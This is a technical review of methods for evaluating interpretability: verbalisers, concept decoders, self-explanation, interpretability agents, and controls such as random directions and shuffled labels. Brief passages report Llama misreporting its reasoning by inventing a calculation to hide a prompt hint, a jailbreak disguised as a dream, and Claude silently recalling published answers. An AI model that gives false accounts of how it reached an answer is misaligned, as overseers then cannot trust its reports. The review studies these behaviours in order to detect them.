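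The language model also adds content of its own. When the researchers showed Gemma 3 the white image without steering, the versions with 4 and 12 billion parameters correctly described a blank space. The 27-billion version, which wrote the descriptions in the main experiments, described a stylised bird in flight. Larger language models nevertheless wrote descriptions with better scores for the same features. The score therefore depends on the language model's skill as well as the feature's clarity, and a low score may mean only that the language model could not put the feature into words.

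Ferrando and colleagues argue that steering avoids a bias in Top-k, which may describe a feature for branches as a bird because birds sit on the branches in its top images. They took the 300 features with the largest difference in IoU between the two methods and had Gemma 3 sort the descriptions into background, animal and other. For InternVL3, Top-k with heat maps changed 125 background descriptions to animal ones, and steering changed none. But the table uses steering's own background descriptions as the baseline, so steering's count seems to be zero by definition. The evidence for the bias comes from the IoU scores, which show that the regions matching "branches" fit these features' activity better than the regions matching "bird".

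### What the input text already gives away

In language models, the same idea is called verbalisation. A researcher runs a text through a target model, copies some of its activations into a second model, the verbaliser, and asks the verbaliser a question about them. The verbaliser is often a copy of the target. The Patchscopes method inserts a single activation into a prompt and needs no training. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) first trains the verbaliser on questions and answers about activations.

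Suppose the text is about the United States, the question is which currency the country uses, and the verbaliser answers "dollar". The target may have worked out the currency and represented it in its activations. But the verbaliser might have recovered the words "United States" from the activations and supplied the currency from its own knowledge. In that case the answer shows only which text the target received, which the researcher already knew.

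Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues tested this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2026) with an input-only baseline, in which a model received the original text and the question but no activations. The six tasks, which earlier work had used to evaluate verbalisers, asked for facts such as a country's currency, an athlete's sport and a star's constellation. The table shows average accuracy.

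| Model | LIT | Patchscopes | Input only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

LIT beat the baseline on a few tasks, such as naming an athlete's sport with Llama (0.84 against 0.76), but overall a model without access to any activations did as well or better. These tasks therefore can't show whether the verbalisers ignored what the target had computed.

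The researchers then checked whether activations contain enough of the input text for the simpler explanation to work. They trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from the activations and had an ordinary Llama answer the questions from the reconstruction. When the reconstruction used activations from every word, Llama's average accuracy over the six tasks was again 0.64.

A better test needs facts that only the target has been trained on, not the verbaliser. Li and colleagues invented people, gave each a country, a favourite food and four other attributes, and fine-tuned the target on their biographies. In one version of the data, the attributes suited the names, so a verbaliser could predict a country from a name. In another they shuffled the attributes, and in the last they made up both the names and the attributes. The accuracies below are for Llama on the person's country.

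| Biographies | Input only | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes suit the names | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| Attributes shuffled | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Names and attributes made up | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

LIT's score of 0.72 is weak evidence of success because verbalisers could guess the answers in the unshuffled version. In the shuffled version, which removes the chance to guess, the verbalisers received activations from a target that had learned the shuffled facts. Their answers matched the original answers better than the ones the target had learned.

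The researchers also trained a verbaliser on the made-up biographies and tested it on two targets, one that had learned them and one that had not. Averaged over the six attributes, LIT's accuracy was 0.24 when the target had learned the biographies and 0.27 when it had not. For Patchscopes, the figures were 0.35 and 0.37. Accuracy seems not to have depended on what the target had learned. Some correct answers could be lucky guesses, since each attribute had at most ten possible values, but guessing would help equally in both cases.

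These results don't rule out verbalisation in general. The models were small, and a simple probe on the activations did little better than LIT, with accuracies from 0.18 to 0.38. The activations may have contained little information about these people that was easy to extract.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, provide evidence that a verbaliser can sometimes report more than it could learn from the prompt or its own training. They trained verbalisers on about a million examples, including questions about hidden instructions, yes-or-no classification, and predicting the words before or after a passage, then tested them on fine-tuned versions of the target that the verbalisers had never encountered. In one test, each target had learned to hint at a secret word without ever writing it. The prompt didn't contain the word, and the verbaliser's training had not revealed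 which word belonged to which target. The verbaliser named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looks inside the model.

So some information did come from the target, even though the verbaliser missed the word about four times in five. Another test is weaker evidence of this because the prompt contained the secret instruction in encoded form. The verbaliser uncovered that instruction 59% of the time, against 52% for the best earlier method.

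Karvonen and colleagues also gave the verbaliser the difference between a model's activations before and after fine-tuning, on the same prompt. Subtracting removes much of what both versions represent about the text and leaves what the fine-tuning changed. From the difference on an innocuous prompt, the verbaliser could identify that one model had learned to give risky financial advice. This method weakens the input-only explanation, though few evaluations use it. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) still lists reconstruction of the text among the reasons such verbalisers are hard to evaluate.

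### Predictive Concept Decoders

A description could also prove its worth by predicting what the model does next. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, built a system around this idea. An encoder reads the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and reduces them, for each token (a word or part of a word), to the 16 strongest of 32,768 learned concepts:

concepts = the 16 largest entries of Wa + b, with all others set to zero

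Here a is the activation vector, and W and b are learned. A decoder, a copy of Llama with a small trained addition, receives the concepts and a question. The encoder never receives the question, so it can't tailor the concepts to a particular answer. Because the decoder doesn't receive the original activations, its only information about them comes from the short list of concepts.

The first stage of training uses 48-token pieces of web text. Llama reads the first 32 tokens, the encoder compresses the activations for tokens 17 to 32 into a short list, and the decoder predicts the last 16 tokens. In the second stage, the decoder learns to answer questions about what Llama assumes about a user, such as the user's job. The researchers held out questions on gender and age for testing. With enough training, the decoder matched a verbaliser that reads the full activations, so using the short list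 did little harm to performance on this task.

The training ties the concepts to predicting the web text rather than Llama's own behaviour. The team also tried training the decoder to match Llama's predictions and found this slightly worse. A decoder can do well at the first stage by recovering what the text was about, which is what the input-only baseline would rely on. The case studies therefore matter more than the training score, but they vary in how well they rule out this possibility.

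In one experiment, the researchers asked Llama for prime numbers it had not memorised, such as the 9,950th, and included the answer in the prompt as a "top-secret shortcut". When they asked Llama whether it had used a shortcut, it tended to invent a clever calculation. The decoder revealed the hint far more often, especially when it could read the full activations. But a decoder could give the same answer just by recovering the prompt, which contained the hint. Testing cases in which Llama received a hint and ignored it would have shown whether the decoder can distinguish a hint Llama used from one that was only in the prompt.

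For jailbreaks, which trick a model into giving harmful instructions, the researchers used something close to an input-only baseline, in which they showed Llama a transcript and asked it what had happened. When attacks disguised the request as a dream, the decoder with the concept list recognised the harmful content in 50% of cases, while every method without the list, including this baseline, stayed below 30%. On a more complicated attack, removing the list more than tripled the decoder's success, apparently because the list was short and lost important information.

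The cleanest test added a vector for one of 58 concepts, such as oceans, to Llama's activations. The prompt was always "Hi.", so it couldn't reveal the concept. Each vector came from the difference between a paragraph about the concept and an unrelated one, so the correct answer was fixed before the decoder wrote anything. GPT-5-mini judged the answers, and the decoder named a directly relevant concept much more often than Llama itself or the verbaliser without a concept list.

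The interpretability of the concepts began to level off at around 100 million training tokens, and ordinary SAEs with 50 active features overtook them on this measure. SAEs also found more features directly related to the added concepts.

Huang and colleagues propose using the concepts to check surprising answers from the decoder. When Llama refused 50 harmful requests, it usually cited the user's safety, but the decoder attributed about half of the refusals to legal liability. In 48 of the 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a description that mentioned legal or formal contexts. This evidence is only partly independent of the decoder's answers. The researchers call it independent because the descriptions came from a separate procedure, but the decoder takes the same concepts as input. The description is also broad enough to include full stops, and the comparison doesn't show how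 often the concept is active when Llama agrees to a request.

Their other example has better support. Llama often answers that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. The decoder mentioned times and dates in about 30% of such comparisons, and date-related concepts were among the most active in over 90%. Earlier researchers had already found that suppressing date-related neurons corrects the error. That intervention didn't involve the decoder or its concepts, and it could have failed.

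### The dispute over privileged access

Barez and colleagues define the privileged access hypothesis as the claim that a model, suitably prompted or trained, can reach internal variables that outsiders can't reliably recover from its behaviour, which gives it an advantage in interpreting itself. If the hypothesis were true, there would be a good reason to let a model explain itself.

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) tests the narrower claim that a model trained to explain itself does so more accurately than other models trained to explain it. Li, Guo and colleagues trained several models to describe SAE features from Llama 3.1 8B. Each model receives a feature's direction as if it were the embedding of a word. If the model differs in size from Llama 3.1 8B, a learned linear map first translates the direction. Another language model then uses each description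 to predict where in a text the direction should be active, and the description's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. The table gives these correlations, multiplied by 100, for SAE features held out of training and for whole activations, which the explainers were not trained on.

| Model that explains Llama 3.1 8B | SAE features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B itself | 45.1 | 49.7 |
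| Llama 3 8B | 44.6 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 40.6 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, map starting from random values | 39.5 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, map trained in advance to align the two models | 45.2 | 33.8 |

Llama 3.1 8B explains itself far better than Qwen explains it. It also explains its own whole activations better than a Llama model with almost nine times as many parameters does. The researchers found a similar pattern when they trained models to predict the effects of replacing an activation or deleting part of the input. They conclude that the advantage comes partly from a model's privileged access to its own internals.

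The scoring is also slightly circular, because the explainers and the model that scores them were trained on the same public collection of feature descriptions. The explainers' descriptions even scored slightly higher than the collection's own, which got 43.3. Still, the final comparison is with the feature's real activity, and it is hard to see why the shared source would favour one explainer over another.

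In May 2026, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel offered a different explanation for a model's advantage in explaining itself in *Can LLMs Introspect?*. A model's layers already work in its own vector space, whereas another model has to translate the vectors first. On this view, the model doesn't need any special ability to inspect itself to have this advantage.

The figures from Li, Guo and colleagues fit this reply rather well. Llama 3 8B, a close relative of the target, explains it about as well as the target explains itself. Training the map in advance raises the 70B model from 12.6 to 33.8 on whole activations and removes its disadvantage on SAE features. Li, Guo and colleagues also report that explainers do better the more similar they are to the target. A gap of about 16 points remains on whole activations, which could reflect privileged access or imperfect translation by the linear map.

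*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests explanations written in ordinary text, without passing any vectors. The researchers took cases in which a model from another family had given the same answer as the model under study, and swapped the two models' explanations. A third model, from yet another family, then tried to predict the behaviour of the model under study. It did better with that model's own explanations, even when the other explainer was stronger. Part of the advantage may come from access to the model's written reasoning, but it also appeared in Gemma 3 models, which don't produce such reasoning. The advantage could also arise without any inspection of internal states, if the way a model justifies an answer reflects habits that also shape its other answers.

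Singh and colleagues argue that a self-report counts as introspection only if it depends on something that the input doesn't reveal and comes from a representation of the model's own internal state, rather than from the ordinary processing that any answer requires. They re-examined an experiment in which a model sees sentences with labels computed from its own activations and must predict the labels of new sentences. A simple probe that received only the word embeddings, before any of the model's layers had processed them, did as well as the model. When the researchers chose labels unrelated to the meaning of the sentences, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the more common label.

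The researchers also tested whether models can detect steering. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B could often tell a steered run from a normal one. But they also reported interference with their activations when the researchers had only written in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a topic. When given a separate option for interference through the prompt, the models couldn't reliably distinguish the two, so they may have detected only that something was unusual.

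The best positive evidence that Singh and colleagues discuss is an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were trained to make choices for 100 imaginary people, each with randomly drawn weights for five attributes of something such as a flat or a refrigerator. The training examples included the choices but not the weights. When the models were then asked how much each attribute counted, their answers correlated with the weights behind their choices at 0.54 and 0.50. Without the training, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about what people like can't explain the result. This satisfies the first condition, though the models may have stored a fact about their preferences during training instead of observing a decision as they made it. By contrast, Barez and colleagues cite a finding that models predict their own sampling temperature, a setting that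 controls how random their output is, no better than they predict other models' temperatures.

The dispute over whether a model introspects matters less than it may seem when choosing which model should write the explanations, because a model can be the most convenient translator of its own activations either way. But that convenience is no reason to trust a particular description, which still has to be checked against something the model didn't supply.

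### Agents that may already know the answer

Some systems also leave the experiments to a language model. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent from Claude Opus 4.1 that studies circuits, the groups of components a model uses to perform a task. In the best-known task, a small language model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". The agent receives a list of the circuit's components, looks at where each attends and what changes when its output is replaced, and proposes further experiments. It then describes each component's role and groups components with similar roles.

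The researchers ran the agent on six circuits that people had already explained in published papers. GPT-5 matched each of the agent's descriptions to a published one. The agent appeared competitive with the experts, but so did a simpler system in which Claude received a fixed set of results and wrote its explanation in one go. The agent made 6,382 calls to its experimental tools and gained no consistent advantage over the simpler system.

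One possible reason is that Claude could already recall some of the answers. When the researchers asked it about the Mary-and-John circuit without giving it any data, it listed specific components and their published roles. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of recalling them. Claude's recall was easy to miss because it never mentioned recognising the task during the analysis and mostly avoided the paper's terms. For another circuit, it showed no direct memory of the paper but could guess an algorithm much like the published one. An agent could therefore score well by recalling or guessing the published conclusions, whatever its experiments showed.

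To find out how much the experiments mattered, Haklay and colleagues mixed the results with randomly rearranged ones. Accuracy on the Mary-and-John circuit hardly changed until the rearranged results made up more than 70% of the mixture, and then dropped sharply. The drop shows that Claude used the evidence. Accuracy may have held steady before the drop because Claude relied on memory or because the original pattern was still visible through the noise.

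Published explanations aren't always a reliable standard for grading an agent's descriptions. One paper described a component as attending to the previous word, but in 150 new examples, the previous token received the most attention only 42% of the time. An agent that described the component differently would have lost marks, even though its description may have been better.

As an alternative, the researchers propose a measure that needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's output. They exchange two sets of weights separately, those that decide where a head looks (KQ) and those that decide what it passes on (OV), and define the distance between heads h₁ and h₂ as

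distance(h₁, h₂) = ½ (√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how much the model's next-word probabilities change after an exchange. The silhouette score measures how well a grouping puts heads close to others in their group and far from the rest. If a head's average distance is p to its own group and q to the nearest other group, its score is (q − p) divided by the larger of p and q, which ranges from −1 to 1. The table gives the average scores.

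| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent | Claude in one go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Mary and John, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Tracking objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Both systems beat random groups, but on most of the circuits they fall well short of the published groups. The comparison with published descriptions had partly hidden this gap. On four of the five circuits, groupings with better scores also tended to agree more with the published groups.

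The measure is based on the behaviour of the model under study, so an agent can't score well merely by sounding like the paper. An agent that remembers the published groups will get their score, but only because those heads are interchangeable to that extent. The measure doesn't test the descriptions, so an agent could group the heads correctly and give every group the wrong role without lowering its score. It also covers only attention heads, and even the published groups sometimes score close to zero. This may mean that the experts grouped the heads badly, or that the weights of heads with the same job in different layers can't simply be swapped. Haklay and colleagues present the measure as a proof of concept and suggest using it to pick the best of several runs. Reporting the chosen run's score would mean using the same examples to select the run and evaluate it, unless the researcher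 measured it again on new ones.

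## Controls that show what score arises without the claimed effect

In a control, the researcher reruns the procedure with the same encoder and scorer but replaces the ingredient that the claim is about. Any score that remains comes from the set-up. Haklay and colleagues used such a control when they scored random groups of attention heads.

| What the researcher replaces | What stays the same | What a pass rules out | What a pass can't rule out |
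|---|---|---|---|
| A feature's direction, with a random direction or another feature's | Strength and place of the edit, scorer | Any edit of that strength would have scored as well | The encoder misrepresents the concept |
| The selected components, with random sets of equal size | The edit, the test | Removing that many components would have helped anyway | The components do a different job from the one in their name |
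| Labels or explanations, with shuffled ones | Inputs, scorer | Any label would have scored as well | The label names something that merely accompanies the concept |
| Concept words, with random or meaningless ones | Encoder, images, selection | Any word would have scored as well | The encoder's vector for the real word is wrong |
| Trained weights, with random ones | Architecture, inputs, method | The inputs and the architecture produce the score by themselves | Training taught the network something other than the concept |

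### Random directions and swapped features

Ferrando and colleagues added a feature's direction to a blank image and asked a language model to describe the result. The description could have come from the prompt or from the model's reaction to any disturbance of that size. To check this, they repeated the procedure for 1,000 features of Gemma 3's encoder, replacing each feature's direction with either a random vector of equal length or the direction of a different feature. They scored each description as if it belonged to the original feature.

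| Direction added | IoU | AUROC | Synthetic activation | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The feature's own | 0.204 | 0.691 | 0.353 | 0.186 |
| Random vector | 0.149 | 0.439 | 0.008 | 0.179 |
| Another feature's | 0.138 | 0.448 | 0.008 | 0.161 |

Synthetic activation falls almost to zero in the controls, so the descriptions depend on the particular direction. But a description of the wrong feature still gets about two-thirds of the IoU and 87% of the CLIP score, so much of those two scores can arise without the right feature. Wrong descriptions score about 0.44 on AUROC, which is a more accurate baseline than the 0.5 that guessing gives in theory. The score may be below 0.5 because generated pictures tend to activate these features less than real photographs do.

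Random vectors get higher CLIP scores than swapped features. A random vector may lead to a vague description that fits most photographs a little, while a swapped feature leads to a definite description of the wrong thing. Both controls are worth running because the gap between right and wrong descriptions is 0.007 with random vectors and 0.025 with swapped features.

Neither control would catch the error when a language model describes the feature for African grassland as "black and white stripes", because descriptions from random vectors would not lead to pictures of the savannah.

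### Random sets of attention heads

In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads that make CLIP vulnerable to typographic attacks. They trained a sparse dictionary on the outputs of the late heads and computed the SemanticLens clarity score for each feature. The top images for a feature that responds to writing have little else in common, so its clarity is low. This may not hold when the images all contain the same few words, which distorts the score in CLIP's space but not in an image-only encoder's. The researchers selected heads whose average clarity was more than one standard deviation below their layer's average, then stopped them from passing information from the image patches to the position that represents the whole image.

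CLIP both selects the heads and classifies the images, but the correct answers come from outside CLIP. The researchers took 5,000 labelled photographs and used an image editor to add the name of a wrong class, for example as a neon sign or a watermark. If silencing the heads works, CLIP should classify more of these images correctly. As a control, the researchers silenced 20 random sets of heads, each the same size as the selected set and from the same late layers. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with the smallest model first.

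| CLIP model | Selected heads | Random sets, average | Random sets, worst to best |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | +18.6 | −5.1 | −35.9 to +11.8 |
| ViT-L/14 | +14.6 | −0.8 | −45.3 to +11.7 |
| ViT-H/14 | +23.3 | +7.9 | −14.1 to +16.5 |
| ViT-g/14 | +18.5 | +4.8 | −19.5 to +16.4 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | +12.8 | −3.7 | −45.6 to +12.6 |

The selected heads beat the best random set on all five models. If the selection were no better than chance, this would happen on a given model one time in 21. The result is therefore good evidence that the selection works, even though the models have similar architectures and training data. Some of the gain is not specific to the selected heads, since random sets on ViT-H/14 recovered 7.9 points on average, about a third of what the selected heads recovered.

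On the largest model, the margin over the best random set is only 0.2 points, and a few more draws might have closed it. Liu and colleagues consider the average a more reliable comparison for this model, but a few sets with very low scores pull it down. The standard deviation is 17.0 points, and the best set is less than one standard deviation above the average, so several sets probably came close to the best. The average therefore partly reflects how often a random set includes a head that CLIP needs. On photographs without added text, random sets lower the score by 3.9 to 11.6 points on average, while the selected heads lower it by at most 3.3. A fairer control might use only random sets that do little damage on such photographs.

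The researchers also tried the method on Gemma 3 12B, which passes image vectors to a language model. They set the heads' outputs to zero and asked 3,166 multiple-choice questions at each level of difficulty. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Questions | No heads removed | Selected heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No misleading text | 94.76 | 94.63 | 94.31 |
| Easy | 50.69 | 51.67 | 51.83 |
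| Medium | 48.61 | 49.65 | 49.62 |
| Hard | 46.65 | 46.90 | 46.02 |

Random heads from the same layers (last column) match the gains of about one point on the easy and medium questions, so those gains aren't evidence that the choice of heads matters. The choice seems to matter only on the hard questions, where the selected heads give 28 more correct answers than the random ones. This comparison uses a single random draw, which is a weak control because the draws varied so much in CLIP. The researchers therefore don't claim that their selection beats random heads in models of this kind.

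### Meaningless text and random words

A control can also show that a component has the wrong name. Liu and colleagues' second way to find the heads was to print a word on a border beside each photograph and measure how much each head's features depended on the patches with the word. They then replaced the words with scrambled letter shapes, a texture, a solid rectangle or a blank border.

Ranking the heads with scrambled shapes gave almost the same order as ranking them with real words, with a rank correlation of 0.978 on ViT-B/16 and 0.794 on ViT-H/14. The measure therefore finds heads that respond to the look of writing, whether or not it has meaning. The researchers also compared each ranking with the accuracy that CLIP recovered when they silenced each head individually. On ViT-B/16, this correlation was 0.569 with real words and about 0.55 with a blank border, so some of the supposed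 text heads in this model may respond to borders instead. On ViT-H/14, it was 0.350 with real words and at most 0.175 without script. Silencing the heads protects CLIP in both models, but "text-reading" describes the heads in ViT-H/14 more accurately.

Earlier work had improved CLIP's zero-shot classification by adding a language model's descriptions of the classes to the class names. In *Waffling around for Performance*, Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023) added random words and strings of characters instead, and accuracy improved by a similar amount. Better accuracy with a description is therefore weak evidence that CLIP uses the description's meaning.

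The stripe study could include a control of this kind. The researcher would encode "a photo of something frabbled", find the twenty SAE features closest to that vector, set them to zero, and measure how far the photographs' similarity to "frabbled" falls. If it also falls by about 0.06, the original result is not evidence of anything specific to stripes. The control has to select features by similarity as well as remove them, because a comparison with twenty random features would mislead in the same way as in the EZPC test.

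CLIP's text vectors can lie close together, so the features nearest to "frabbled" may include many of those nearest to "striped". The researcher should check the overlap, perhaps subtract the average text vector first, and use many nonsense words, since some will resemble real ones. Even a clear pass would show only that CLIP treats "striped" differently from nonsense, which it would also do if its vector for "striped" meant "African animal". Real words for things that often accompany stripes, such as "savannah", make a harder control.

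### Shuffled labels

Probes have a similar problem, because a probe may score well by memorising even if the network does not represent the property. To control for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, the same wherever the word occurred, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. The difference between accuracy on the real task and on the random one, which they called selectivity, is a better guide than accuracy alone to whether the network represents the property.

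The value of a shuffled-label control depends on how the labels are shuffled. Suppose a probe on CLIP's activations separates striped animals from plain ones with 95% accuracy. If the researcher shuffles the labels photograph by photograph, almost any probe will fall to chance on new photographs, so the control is too easy to pass. A better control gives each species a random label, so that zebras and frogs might be A and tigers and bears B. If a probe trained on these labels still reaches about 95% on new photographs, it can do the task by recognising species, and the original accuracy is no longer evidence that CLIP represents stripes. If accuracy drops, the original probe probably relies on something the striped animals share, though this need not be their stripes.

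### Untrained networks and partly random SAEs

Another control applies the same interpretability method to the network after randomising its weights. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* for methods that highlight the pixels behind a decision. If the map looks much the same as it did before randomisation, it can't be explaining what the network learned.

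Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the check to SAEs. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. A language model wrote explanations for 100 features from each SAE. In a test called fuzzing, it then judged whether the tokens marked in a text fitted a given explanation.

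In the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped. To show that the test could fail, the researchers fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's usual vector, and the scores dropped almost to chance. The structure of the text therefore seems to be enough for a high score. Features of the random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens, which makes them easy to explain. In the trained networks, features became less tied to single tokens in later layers. That difference is a sign of learning, but the fuzzing score doesn't measure it. The score did distinguish trained from random networks better in small models, where the gap between them was wider.

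The stripe study would fail this control, because removing features chosen for their closeness to "striped" lowers the score even when their directions are random.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, keep the trained network and randomise part of the SAE instead. They first tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew. They built each data point from about 20 of 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, then trained SAEs with 3,200 features. When all directions were equally common, one popular type of SAE reproduced about 67% of the variance in the data but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 directions (a cosine above 0.8 counted as recovery). Another type recovered nearly all of them. In a more realistic test, where some directions were much more common than others, the best type recovered 43% of the directions and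 the other three recovered between 7% and 9%. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found the right features.

One study used activations from the language model Gemma 2 2B to compare ordinary sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with versions that kept either the features' directions or the patterns that activate them fixed at random values. In a milder version, each direction could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The partly random SAEs scored 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on predicting concepts from a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 on targeted edits of facts.

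These results count against the measures more than against SAEs, because each baseline still learns something. With a cosine of 0.8, for example, up to 36% of a direction's squared length can come from training. Korznikov and colleagues conclude only that current measures aren't enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful features. They recommend their baselines as a minimum check, and if a new SAE doesn't clearly beat them, there is little reason to think it has discovered anything.

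### Rules that ignore the explanation

Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, asks how well one can do on a test of explanations without using the explanation. The approach resembles the input-only baseline for verbalisers, except that Chen's rules ignore the text too and use only how the test was put together, such as where the marks are.

Most of the data come from Neuronpedia, a public website that stores SAE features with their explanations and scores. Chen took 500 random features of GPT-2 small and 1,001 stored fuzzing runs. The site had cut each positive example to 17 tokens around the feature's strongest activation, so the strongest token was in the middle in 91.3% of cases. The negative examples had marks in arbitrary positions, almost never in the middle. They also had more marks, an average of 3.6 compared with 1.9 in the positive examples. One can therefore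 answer most items correctly by checking whether the middle token is marked or by counting the marks.

| Test data | Rule | Score of the rule | Score of the language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, 1,001 runs | Say yes if the middle token has a mark | 0.979 | 0.838 |
| GPT-2 small, 1,001 runs | Say yes if the number of marks differs from that in the negatives | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 27 runs | The same counting rule | 0.981 | 0.794 |
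| OpenAI's test of 400 GPT-2 XL neurons | Predict activity in the first five texts | 0.227 | 0.160 |

The first three rows give balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on positives and accuracy on negatives, so guessing yields 0.5. The last row gives the correlation between predicted and actual activity. In OpenAI's files, the five texts that most strongly activate a neuron always come first, but GPT-4, which made the predictions, never received this order.

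At least one simple rule beats the language models on both sets of stored fuzzing runs. The 0.979 figure is uncertain because Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen had to rebuild them from a version of the code that he inferred. If the marks in the negatives were in random positions, the middle-token rule would score 0.880 and beat the language models on only about half the runs. The counting rule doesn't depend on those positions, so its result is stronger evidence.

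Because a rule can score 0.97 without the explanation, a score of 0.84 is weak evidence that the explanation is good. This does not show that the language models relied on the middle-token cue. The cue pointed to the wrong answer in only 16 items for each model, and the models rarely followed it there. Chen also did not find that the cue changes which features look best. For 49 features, the ranking on Neuronpedia's snippets correlated at 0.73 with the ranking on text without the cue.

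The remedies follow from a simple bound. For a rule that uses only the marks,

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ (1 + D)

where D measures how differently the marks are distributed in positives and negatives, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. If the negatives get their marks from the same distribution as the positives, no such rule can beat guessing. Chen derived this remedy but didn't build a test with it. He did remove the position cue, by cutting ordinary web text at random points, which lowered the correlation for a rule that always predicts activity in the middle to 0.003. He also recommends reporting how well a scorer predicts activity within each text, since a scorer can otherwise gain by telling active texts from inactive ones, and publishing the best explanation-free rule beside every score.

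Both scorers evidently use the explanations, since shuffling them among the features brought the correlation close to zero on the text cut at random points. Jev, a commercial model that chooses between fixed answers, reached a correlation of 0.331 when given the right explanations and 0.013 when given shuffled ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlations were 0.194 and 0.019.

Shuffling can be misleading when the scorer was trained on flawed data. Chen trained a small model on Neuronpedia's snippets, and it scored 0.526 on new features. It kept 31% of that score with shuffled explanations and 12% with blank ones, which suggests that it depended heavily on the explanations. But the same kind of model, trained without any explanations, scored 0.438, or 83% of the original. Removing an input the model was trained with shows how much that model relies on it, but measuring what score is possible without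 the input requires training a model that never had it.

### How much the pipeline moves the score

Comparing a score with a control also requires knowing how much the score varies when nothing important has changed. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) measured this variation for four ways of scoring SAE explanations, on the language models Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. The study varied the collection of texts, the random sample of examples from it, the model that writes the explanation, and the wording of the explanation. It also compared three types of SAE, which is the usual purpose of such scores.

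For every score on both models, the four choices together accounted for more variance than the type of SAE. When the score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity on Pythia-160M, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variance and the type of SAE for less than 7%. The researchers also report the intraclass correlation,

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within a feature)

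which is near 1 if each feature keeps its score across repetitions and near 0 if its score is mostly noise. For the same score, the ICC was 0.86 when only the wording of the explanation changed and −0.02, effectively zero, when the draw changed. A low ICC can also mean that the features differ little in quality, and a feature for legal language may deservedly score worse on computer code. But a new draw from the same texts shouldn't change which features look best. In these tests, the ten best features from one draw overlapped with the ten best from another about as much as random choices would, except under fuzzing, where the overlap was better but still poor.

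Averages over many features are steadier than scores for single features. On Pythia-160M, the average score for telling active texts from inactive ones ranged from 0.655 to 0.688 across four collections of text. That range is about as wide as the gap in interpretability that Korznikov and colleagues found between partly random SAEs (0.87) and trained ones (0.90). Their comparison also rests on a single run, so we can't tell whether the trained SAEs are even slightly more interpretable.

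van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating an evaluation with several draws before interpreting it. They advise caution if the ICC is below 0.5 or if the overlap between the top features is less than twice what chance would give. They also want papers to name the texts, the sampling method, the number of draws and the explaining model, and to report at least one measure of stability. Their own results cover one layer per model, at most 267 features per condition and a single scoring model, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere.

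### Selecting on one half and testing on the other

Picking the ten best features on one sample and reporting their scores on that same sample would be double dipping. Data splitting avoids this by dividing the images or texts into two halves before the researcher looks at any results. The researcher makes every choice (which features, which threshold, which layer) using one half and reports only the score on the other.

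To see what this does and doesn't correct, write a feature's score on half h as

Sₕ = g + b + nₕ

where g is how well the feature really matches the concept, b is the encoder's systematic error for that feature, and nₕ is the noise in that half. Suppose all three are independent, with normal distributions, mean 0 and variance 1. If the researcher selects a feature because it scored 3 on the first half, each part contributed 1 on average.

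| Part of the score | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Real match with the concept | 1 | 1 |
| Encoder's systematic error | 1 | 1 |
| Noise | 1 | 0 |
| Expected score | 3 | 2 |

The second half has fresh noise, which averages zero, so the expected score falls from 3 to 2. The encoder's error doesn't change, because the same encoder scores both halves. With enough photographs to remove the noise, the two halves would agree perfectly, and a researcher might take this as confirmation even though the encoder's error would still make up half of the expected score.

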